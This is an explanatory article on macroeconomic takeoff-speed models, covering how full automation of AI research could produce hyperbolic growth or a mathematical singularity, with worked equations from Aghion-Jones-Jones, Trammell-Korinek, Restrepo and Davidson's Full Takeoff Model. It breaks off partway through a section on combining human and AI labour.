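# Takeoff-speed macro models: how full automation of AI research could produce a sudden singularity

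## How growth models produce a singularity

Takeoff-speed macro models are small mathematical simulations in which AI does some or all of the research that improves AI. Economists and AI forecasters build them to study whether progress would move slowly, compound steadily or keep accelerating if AI did all of that research. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from a stated partial level of ability or automation to full automation or superhuman ability. In some models this takes a few years, and a variable such as the efficiency of AI software reaches infinity on a definite date, which modellers call a singularity in the mathematical sense. In other models with much the same equations but different numbers, progress slows down or levels off.

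The underlying idea dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

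Good's premises can all be true without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5, and each later gain is also half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Good needed a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes this premise as the key issue. It might be true, but it is a claim about quantities, so the meaning of "better" isn't enough to establish it.

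Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, which he uses as a simple starting example and not as evidence about AI. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If none had been, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average. Whether a feedback loop sustains itself is a separate question from how fast it runs, and the growth models also treat the two separately.

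### The idea production function

Growth economists have an equation for the rate of new ideas, given the research effort going in and the stock of ideas already found. They call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work a given set of chips can do. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

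The two exponents do the interesting work. λ, the parallelization exponent, lies between 0 and 1 and covers the losses from having many people work at once: they duplicate each other's results, and some steps have to wait for other steps. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done in a year. β is the exponent of diminishing returns, and it captures the fact that ideas get harder to find. Economists talk of "fishing out", since the easy fish go first. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect plain:

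growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 1, every doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that a fixed research staff can sustain, so a steady growth rate requires ever more researchers. This is semi-endogenous growth theory, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort yields about r doublings of the technology. We can therefore measure r by dividing the growth rate of research outputs by the growth rate of research inputs, as is done in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought.

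So far the researchers are human. Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the physical computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it: L = C × A. (The product also goes by the name of effective compute.) Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

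Better software now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. It supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate with exponent λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate with exponent β. With the stock of chips fixed, everything depends on which exponent is larger, in other words on whether r is above or below 1. Take λ = 0.5 throughout:

- **r below 1.** With β = 1, r is 0.5, and each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Progress never stops but it keeps slowing.
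- **r equal to 1.** With β = 0.5, every doubling takes the same time. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- **r above 1.** With β = 0.25, r is 2, and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on a finite date.

Replacing human labour with AI labour turns a theory in which progress naturally slows into one in which it can accelerate to a singularity. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer is hard to pin down. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for its version of r in AI software.

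### When the singularity arrives

A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows how growth can reach infinity in finite time. Suppose AI does the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run at twice the speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

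The general case needs one more symbol. Write ε for the exponent on A in the growth rate (so ε = λ − β when AI does all the research), set the starting level of A to 1, and call the starting growth rate g₀. Then

growth rate of A = g₀ × A^ε

and each small gain dA takes a time of dA / (g₀ × A^(1+ε)). Adding up those times from A = 1 all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

T = ∫₁^∞ dA / (g₀ × A^(1+ε)) = 1 / (ε × g₀)

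The total is finite if ε is positive, however small. Otherwise it is infinite and there is no singularity.

If ε = 0.5, an economy that starts at 2% growth a year reaches its singularity after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. A technology that starts at 70% a year follows the same equation but gets there in 2.9 years. People living through the first fifty years of the hundred-year path would have trouble telling it from an ordinary economy. The first doubling takes 29 years, compared with 35 years at a steady 2%, and growth is only 4% in year 50. It reaches 20% in year 90 and 200% in year 99.

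The value of r alone can show that a singularity occurs, but not that it occurs soon. Suppose r is 2 and growth starts at 70% a year. With λ = 1, ε is 0.5 and the singularity is 2.9 years away. With λ = 0.5, ε is 0.25 and it is 5.7 years away. Forethought makes the same point in terms of doubling times, then picks λ = 0.6 and concedes that it knows of no good evidence about the value. The starting growth rate matters just as much. If a singularity occurs at all, an automation shock that immediately makes research ten times faster cuts the wait to a tenth. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarizes a model by Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti as one where AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years.

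### Why people stop the loop and machines may restart it

For most of history, human population growth created the kind of feedback that AI might create. Higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted such a model to very long-run data and, as Ord recounts, found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which is a hyperbolic pattern.

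Growth stopped accelerating because people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that growth in world output stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century, just as population growth was slowing in middle- and high-income countries, as semi-endogenous theory predicts. They allow that economists can reasonably disagree about how well the theory fits the distant past, where the data are poor. The evidence for the recent period is stronger. More output no longer produces more people, so L rises slowly whatever happens to A, and the growth rate stays modest.

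In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe today's economy as one where capital accumulates with output, labour does not, and the scarcer of the two limits production. If machines can do whatever workers do, labour no longer limits production. In the simplest version, machines build machines, and output grows exponentially even without new ideas, at a rate set by how many machines one machine can build in a year. If technology also improves, the growth rate keeps rising.

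Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate growth in the version without new ideas. Using published estimates of hardware prices and the brain's computing power, they put the cost of chips that match one human brain at about $15,000. If AI software used those chips as well as the brain uses its neurons, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, with no technological progress and no fall in hardware prices. This result depends heavily on the assumption about software, but a saving rate of a fifth is not unusual, and growth this fast doesn't require a singularity.

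Adding research back in makes a singularity easier to get. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machines supply all the labour, and growth is hyperbolic whenever r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1. So r can be well below 1. At their figure of 0.32 for the US economy, growth is hyperbolic if the exponent on capital is above 0.68. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call this channel, in which higher output funds more research, the economic feedback loop. In their technological feedback loop, better technology speeds up research directly. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote at Jones's request. The proof reduces a model with capital and ideas to a single "loop gain", which has to exceed 1 for a singularity.

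### Weak links

Everything up to this point has let machines do every task. If they can do only some, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose AI research consists of two equally important tasks, writing code and deciding what to test. AI writes the code, in amount X. Humans do the deciding, in amount H, which stays at 1. A standard formula for total research effort is

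effort = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of X × H. Here is what happens to total effort as the AI writes more and more code:

| Code written by AI (X) | Effort at σ = 0.3 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

Coding and human judgement are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, so abundant code can almost entirely make up for scarce judgement, but they are complements if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.3, a million times as much code raises research effort by only about a third, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Economists call tasks like human judgement in this example weak links, because they limit the total however much there is of everything else.

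The case σ = 1, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is the dividing line. The human task still slows progress, but enough code makes up for any shortage of it, so a partly automated economy can reach a singularity. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks and a fixed supply of humans does the rest. Research effort then grows with A^f, so ε becomes λf − β, which is positive whenever f is greater than 1/r. With r = 2, automating more than half of the tasks is enough for a singularity, even if humans do the rest forever, though it may be far off. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, going from full automation to 60% cuts ε from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the wait from any given starting growth rate five times as long.

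That route does not lead to a singularity when σ is below 1. With unlimited AI labour and σ = 0.3, automating half of the tasks multiplies research effort by at most 1.35, automating 90% by at most 2.7, and automating 99% by at most 7.2. These limits rise to about 2.7, 27 and 720 if the researchers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks. But even after a 720-fold increase, research effort stops growing, ideas keep getting harder to find, and the growth rate falls. A singularity requires machines to take over the remaining tasks too, until f reaches 1. In a model with σ below 1, the assumption about how quickly the last few tasks are automated therefore deserves the most scrutiny.

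Theory does not determine σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human researchers. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between labour and capital across today's economy is no greater than 1. But that figure comes from machines that cannot do most jobs, and they consider the central question to be whether AI will make capital a much closer substitute for labour.

Natural resources are another possible weak link, because AI labour cannot create more land. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed resource with σ below 1 would eventually halt growth. They doubt that this would happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that has not risen appreciably, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. They prefer to treat land as Cobb-Douglas, which rules out a singularity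 but still allows very fast growth. With a land share of 5% and technology growth of 1% a year, their formula gives output growth of 20% a year under full automation, a rate no economy has ever sustained, compared with 1.5% when the capital share is a third.

### What the infinity stands for

No economy will produce infinite output and no chip will run infinitely efficient software. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes otherwise. A modeller who reports a singularity in 2032 is claiming that growth will keep accelerating along roughly this curve until, some time before 2032, it runs into a limit that the equation leaves out. Similarly, an exponential curve describes bacteria in a dish very well until they run out of food. The curve's usefulness depends on how much growth is possible before the limit. If software could still improve a billionfold, hyperbolic growth might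 describe nearly all of that improvement, even if it took only a few years. If software could improve only tenfold, growth would depart from the curve before software had improved much.

Ord's more basic objection is that the equations let every improvement feed back into research at once, whereas real AI systems come in generations, each of which takes time to design and train. If there is any minimum time a generation can take, only finitely many can occur before a given date, so there can be no singularity, however large the gain from each one. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortens each generation, settle into a very fast exponential once generations can get no shorter, and then level off.

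Ord's point about infinity seems right, but it matters less for takeoff speed, because progress can be alarmingly quick without a singularity. He notes that a tenfold speed-up alone would produce a decade of AI progress each year.

### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in output

"Takeoff" can refer to growth in what AI systems can do or in how much the economy produces, and a model of one need not predict much about the other. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth only in terms of output, as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak as the baseline avoids counting recoveries from disasters. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year meets this definition, but its growth is exponential, so it never reaches a singularity.

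An intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up could each happen without the other. Yudkowsky insists that they are different theses, and his example is the economist Robin Hanson's model in which computers run copies of human minds. World output doubles in months in that model, though nobody is smarter than a human. In the opposite case, AI software improves a thousandfold inside a few data centres while output barely rises, because factories, power lines and robots take years to build. Consistent with this, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone raises economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not.

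The capability models mostly track something narrower than intelligence. When A is software efficiency, a rise in A means more AI workers per chip, each as clever as before, so Ord suggests calling this growth a "labour explosion". He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. The choice of measure can also create an infinity by itself. If A is the average time a system works between mistakes, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured, even though it may still be unable to do many other things.

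## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating goods and ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents a small model in which machines take over tasks in both the production of goods and the search for ideas. Most later models of AI and growth extend it. The three economists treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, so they can check the model against history before using it to speculate.

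### One equation for capital and one for ideas

The version that can reach a singularity without complete automation starts with an equation for output:

Y = A^τ × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is a fixed number of workers, and α is the share of goods tasks that machines do. The exponent τ measures how strongly ideas raise output: with the same machines and workers, 1% more ideas gives τ% more output. Society invests a fixed fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year:

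dK/dt = s × Y − d × K

The second equation is an idea production function with machines in it:

dA/dt = K^f × S^λ × A^(1−β)

S is a fixed number of scientists, f is the share of research tasks that machines do, and β is again the exponent of diminishing returns. (The chapter writes σ for τ, β for f, and 1 − φ for β.) Both equations are Cobb-Douglas. They include no separate penalty for machines working in parallel, so r, the returns to research, is 1/β once machines do all the research. Multiplying f by a parallelization exponent would account for any duplicated work among a huge number of AI researchers.

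### The gain around the loop

New ideas raise output, some of that output is invested in machines, and the machines produce more ideas. We can test whether this loop amplifies itself by tracing the effect of a 1% increase in ideas through each step.

Output rises by τ% at once. Some of the extra output becomes machines, which raise output again, and when capital has caught up it is τ/(1−α)% higher. With τ = 1 and α = 1/3 that is 1.5%. In research, each extra 1% of capital raises the flow of ideas by f%. But ideas get harder to find, so the stock of ideas can rise by only f/β% before its growth rate is back where it started. The gain around the whole loop is the product of the two effects:

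γ = τ/(1−α) × f/β = τf / ((1−α)β)

If γ is above 1, each round of the feedback loop produces a larger gain than the last, and growth accelerates to a singularity. If γ equals 1, growth is exponential. If γ is below 1, the gains shrink with each round, and growth keeps slowing unless the population grows.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition more quickly by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(β(γ−1)). This is the equation from the previous section with ε = β(γ−1), so A explodes when ε is positive. The shortcut isn't a proof, because capital can't stay proportional to output when growth is accelerating.

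Philip Trammell found that the last step of the original proof does not follow, and supplied a correct proof of the same result, in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), a review for the open peer-review service The Unjournal. A search for a shorter proof led to the one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which Jones published in January 2026.

The short proof depends on a change of variables. Capital appears in its own equation as K^α and ideas appear in theirs as A^(1−β), and these terms make the system awkward. Define k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β, and both terms cancel. Leaving out depreciation for the moment,

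dk/dt = c₁ × a^n, where n = τ/β

da/dt = c₂ × k^m, where m = f/(1−α)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each variable now drives only the other one, and n × m is γ. Eliminating k shows that, once a is large, it grows at least as fast as

da/dt = c₃ × a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

The solution to this equation reaches infinity in finite time only if η > 1. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1. Depreciation grows only in proportion to k, while the feedback grows faster, so depreciation can delay the explosion but cannot prevent it.

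The same algebra gives the date of the singularity, which can be far off. If α, f and β are all 1/2 and τ is 1, then γ is 2. With these values, an economy on its accelerating path, with ideas growing at 2% a year and output at 3.5%, is 200 years from its singularity (again without depreciation). The shortcut of assuming that capital adjusts instantly would give 100 years.

The saving rate s does not appear in γ. Seth Benzell, the other economist who reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, thinks its fixed saving rate is a serious omission. In Benzell's models, young people save out of their wages, so automation that shrinks the wage share also shrinks investment, sometimes by enough to leave later generations poorer. Trammell and Korinek show that investors with standard preferences would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Benzell's effect depends on who owns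 the machines, so it could matter a good deal in practice. It is a reason to doubt the assumption of a fixed s, but it doesn't challenge the algebra of the loop.

### Putting numbers into γ

With τ = 1, β = 3.1 and α = 1/3, roughly capital's share of income today, full automation of research (f = 1) gives

γ = 1 / (0.667 × 3.1) ≈ 0.48

That is less than half of what a singularity requires. With research fully automated, the condition reduces to Erdil and Besiroglu's, so γ exceeds 1 only if machines do more than about 68% of goods tasks.

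The value of β comes from the US economy, where the number of researchers has grown about three times as fast as the technology they produce. Trammell and Korinek also report an estimate by the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research. If so, headcounts exaggerate how much harder ideas have become to find. Correcting for this raises r from about a third to about 0.6. The corrected figure suits AI well, because a laboratory can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow without lowering average ability.

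| Returns to research (r = 1/β) | γ with research fully automated and α = 1/3 | Goods tasks machines must do if f = 1 | Goods tasks machines must do if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.48 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.5 | any share above 0% | 50% |

So a change in how economists count researchers almost doubles γ and brings an economy much like today's close to the threshold. The estimates also vary widely between industries. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce, which would put r near 5 if none of that progress came from discoveries made in other industries. A single β for the whole economy doesn't capture this variation, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have since extended the condition to many sectors.

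Even with γ below 1, the transition could bring a few decades of dramatic change. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with r at a third and people still needed in production, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. But they calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 would support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years, and information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2% of US output. Research effort could therefore multiply many times over before the long-run formula became a good guide to growth.

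### Other routes to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is what "singularity" means here. They interpret the futurist Ray Kurzweil's singularity of around 2045 as the start of a Type I explosion, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's as a Type II.

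If machines do all the goods tasks and technology, A, improves at a constant rate g set outside the model, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines. Output grows at the rate g + sA − d, where s is the share of output invested and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. This is a Type I explosion, because growth keeps rising but never becomes infinite. Suppose an economy invests a fifth of its output, a machine initially makes a third of its own value in goods each year, 5% of machines wear out annually, and technology improves by 2% a year. Growth then starts at 3.7%, passes 10% after 35 years and passes 23% after 70.

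If all of research is automated but none of production, output is A × L, and a singularity requires β below 1. The same condition applies to AI software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips with λ = 1, although with automated research the extra researchers come from investment.

The strongest result is that completely automating both sectors produces a singularity for any β, however quickly ideas get harder to find, because γ grows without limit as α approaches 1. In a review reproduced by The Unjournal, Trammell complains that this "could have been the paper's headline result" and that the chapter never quite states it. The complaint is fair, because under the Cobb-Douglas assumption β matters only for whether partial automation is enough to produce a singularity.

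The chapter's last example is an intelligence explosion in which AI improves its own ability at cognitive tasks until that ability becomes infinite. Production also requires physical tasks, and Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that these are essential. Output therefore becomes infinite only if the superintelligence can also raise productivity at physical tasks without limit.

### What could slow an automated search for ideas

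Complete automation would not remove every obstacle. Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why ideas get harder to find, and AI affects them differently. The first is the burden of knowledge. People must learn more and more before they can add anything, and their lives and memories are limited. An AI that can absorb far more of what is known might escape this burden, which would lower β. The second is fishing out. Researchers find the easier ideas first, leaving the harder ones, and AI would not change that. Estimates of β from human research combine both effects, so they may be too pessimistic for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

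A more basic doubt concerns the idea production function. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out, most economic work on AI research uses the semi-endogenous form, in which a shortage of researchers holds back progress. The data determine the ratio of λ to β, but not whether both are large or close to zero. If both are close to zero, extra researchers barely help, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then has a ceiling, and automating research only raises growth to that ceiling. They add that faster hardware might raise the ceiling, which would reopen the question.

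Incentives could also limit growth. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need a first step by machines and a second by people. Each innovation earns money only until the next one replaces it. If AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, an innovator has no time to profit, so nobody pays for the human step and growth tapers off. This mechanism depends on people still doing part of the work and on private firms paying for it, so it has little bearing on fully automated or government-funded research.

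### Growth at the pace of the remaining tasks

Historical evidence counts against the Cobb-Douglas assumption for production. If σ were 1, output per person would grow at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, so every wave of automation would raise both growth and capital's share of income. Machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year and the capital share was fairly stable. Aghion and colleagues therefore treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

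Automation then acts like an improvement in labour and a dilution of capital. The same machines have to cover more tasks while the same workers concentrate on fewer, so each remaining human task gets more labour. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, effective labour grows at a rate of θ/(1−σ) with no change in the number of workers (Jones 2025, in slides also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*). With σ = 0.5 and θ = 1%, that is 2% a year. In the chapter's simulation of such an economy, workers end up with about two-thirds of all income even though their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero.

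In research the same process gives

growth rate of ideas = (θ/(1−σ) + growth rate of the number of scientists) / β

With β = 0.5, a constant number of scientists and the values above, ideas grow at 4% a year. Doubling θ raises this to 8%. Growth never accelerates beyond the pace that θ sets as long as f stays below 1, even if 99.99% of research is automated. But if f reached 1 with the same β, there would be a singularity.

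The formula assumes that machines accumulate faster than effective research labour. With a constant population, this holds when β is below 1. At β = 3.1 it doesn't hold, so machines become the scarce input and even steady exponential growth is impossible.

Continued automation does not necessarily raise growth, since the 2% trend already includes decades of it. According to Jones, the way AI could raise growth without full automation is by raising θ. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model with σ well below 1 and find that growth does accelerate, but remarkably slowly.

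### The last human task

Whether f can reach 1 depends on whether there is a hardest task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank all human tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computation a machine needs to do them. They assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially, as chips have improved under Moore's law. If task complexity has an upper bound, machines eventually reach it and f becomes 1. Otherwise, f approaches 1 but never reaches it.

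Korinek and Suh argue that human capabilities are bounded because the brain has finite computing power. They regard new kinds of jobs as new combinations of old elementary tasks, so new jobs don't contradict the bound. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result. Trammell and Korinek agree that human capabilities are finite, but warn that extrapolating from existing lists of job tasks may badly underestimate the distance to full automation, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing. The case for a bound seems strong to me as an argument about the end point, but it provides almost no information about when we would reach it.

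Korinek and Suh mainly study wages. If the supplies of capital and labour are fixed, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, because plentiful machines do the automated tasks and workers concentrate on the scarce ones. Later the workers crowd into so few tasks that their work is no longer scarce, and wages fall. With ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ = 0.2, the wage climbs to nearly seven times its starting level when machines can do about 83% of tasks. It then drops by about 85%, back to where it began, by the time they can do 91%. The wage stops falling at that point, and from then on labour and capital are interchangeable at the margin, even though some tasks still require a person.

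In a growing economy, wages depend on whether automation outpaces capital accumulation. New machines make the remaining human work more valuable, so fast investment postpones the fall in wages. If there is no upper bound on how hard tasks can be, and enough very hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a bound, wages collapse when automation is complete, however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, based on a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. The speed of the takeoff is an assumption, since they choose the date of full automation and use the model to calculate the consequences. A singularity becomes possible only when they add a research sector that can also be automated.

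The initial rise in wages is a more dependable result than the eventual fall. Trammell and Korinek point out that two versions of the production function can fit the historical data equally well and still imply different wages after full automation. The fall is a real possibility, but its size depends on quantities nobody can observe yet.

### Automated science without a singularity

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion either. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. Some work, likely including energy production, logistics and science, is a bottleneck: output cannot grow indefinitely unless this work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, so output can grow indefinitely without more of it. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all of the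 bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would limit output.

Wages then cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages still stay at least as high as in an economy with no compute. This is closer to Korinek and Suh's wage collapse than it sounds, because wages in their model also end up at the level they would have had with no automation.

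In the version with automated science, ideas get harder to find at rate β, and the long-run growth rate of output is

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows at 30% a year and β is 3.1, output grows at about 40% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu would count that as explosive growth, but the rate stays at 40% and there is no singularity.

Restrepo automates at least as much as Aghion and colleagues do in their most explosive case, but treats the supply of machines differently. In Aghion and colleagues' model, society buys machines with part of its output, so better ideas lead to more machines. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, regardless of what science discovers or how rich the economy becomes.

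Changing that one premise reverses the result. Let compute, Q, grow through investment, and write Z for the level of technology. Leaving out constants,

dQ/dt = Z × Q

dZ/dt = Z^(1−β) × Q

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dQ/dZ = Z^β, so Q ends up proportional to Z^(1+β). Substituting this into the second equation makes the growth rate of Z proportional to Z. This hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity for any value of β.

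Restrepo's model also rules out the software route. The compute needed for each task falls to a fixed minimum and stays there, so after that no discovery can reduce the compute that AI researchers need. In both respects, the supply of AI research labour does not depend on research progress.

Restrepo justifies the growth of compute by citing historical regularities such as Moore's law, and notes that a growth explosion would require explosive growth in compute. But Moore's law itself resulted from heavy investment and a growing research workforce. A fixed growth rate is a reasonable approximation for the few years in which chip supply depends on factories and power plants already under construction. It is much harder to defend over decades in which AI designs the chips and the economy that pays for them grows by 40% a year.

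## The Full Takeoff Model

In the models so far, the modeller sets how fast automation spreads, and the equations calculate the consequences. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) introduced a simulation that calculates the pace of automation too. AI can do more tasks once developers train bigger systems, and developers can train bigger systems sooner if AI already does part of the research on chips and software. Tom Davidson built this Full Takeoff Model at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs.

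The Full Takeoff Model was the first detailed simulation of the whole loop in which investment leads to automation and automation leads to more investment. Its forecasts are out of date because Davidson chose the inputs in 2022 and 2023. Its structure is still worth knowing because a few guesses determine nearly all of the results.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive work

In this model, takeoff speed is the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by how much people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any work that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so plumbing includes many of them, such as diagnosing a fault and working out how to fix it. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year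 if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are also enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

At the starting point, AI's work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion, about half of it went to labour, and AI would be doing 20% of that work. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach it, and if it were 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

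This measures what AI could do, so the economy may lag well behind. It is also hard to observe, because nobody keeps a list of all cognitive tasks and checks them off. (Later models start from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which researchers can test.)

### One time step

The simulation advances in small steps and repeats the same calculations at each.

The model starts with investment, which grows at roughly its old pace until AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, when investors "wake up" to AI's value. After that, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, while the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year and the people in software research by 25%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full-length account, bases the growth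 rate of chip spending on weak analogies, including how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War and how long it takes to build a chip factory.

Investment in research then improves the technology. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys. For software, the return to research, r, is about 1.25 doublings, compared with five for hardware. Better software runs immediately on every existing chip, but factories have to make new chips before a better chip design has any effect. Davidson also lowers r steadily towards zero as hardware and software approach their physical limits, so the simulation can produce a very steep rise, but the rise eventually levels off and never reaches infinity.

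Next, the program calculates the size of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

An AI can perform a task if the effective compute used to train it exceeds the amount needed for that task. It takes over the task if there are also enough chips to run it. There usually are, because training the most capable systems requires far more computation than running them. Under Davidson's best-guess assumptions, the world could run about ten trillion copies of the first AI able to do every cognitive task.

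Finally, the newly automated tasks raise both output and research effort. Higher output pays for more chips (the economic feedback loop), and more research effort improves chips and software (the technological feedback loop). The model omits any AI speedup of research in other fields, and this makes its takeoff somewhat slower.

### Combining people with AI

A simplified version of the model uses the Cobb-Douglas case. Software research effort is then

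R = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of people, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the automated share. Hardware research also needs laboratory equipment, and the production of goods and services needs machines and buildings. Write K for this physical capital:

hardware research effort = K^0.3 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.7

world output = K^0.5 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.5

If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds more to the growth of research effort than new human staff do once it performs about 25% of the tasks. The crossover for spending on chips comes at about 45%.

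The simulation itself uses an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, so the remaining human tasks are weak links. If AI labour spreads evenly over its tasks and people spread evenly over theirs, total cognitive work is

N = [f × (C/f)^ρ + (1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here C is measured in human workers. Davidson takes ρ = −0.5, or σ = 0.67, for the tasks in both production and research. If AI does as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, cognitive work rises by a factor of 1/(1−f), because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With unlimited AI labour, the factor is 1/(1−f)^3. The last column below shows the factor with unlimited AI labour for the lower elasticity in the earlier example of coding and human judgement.

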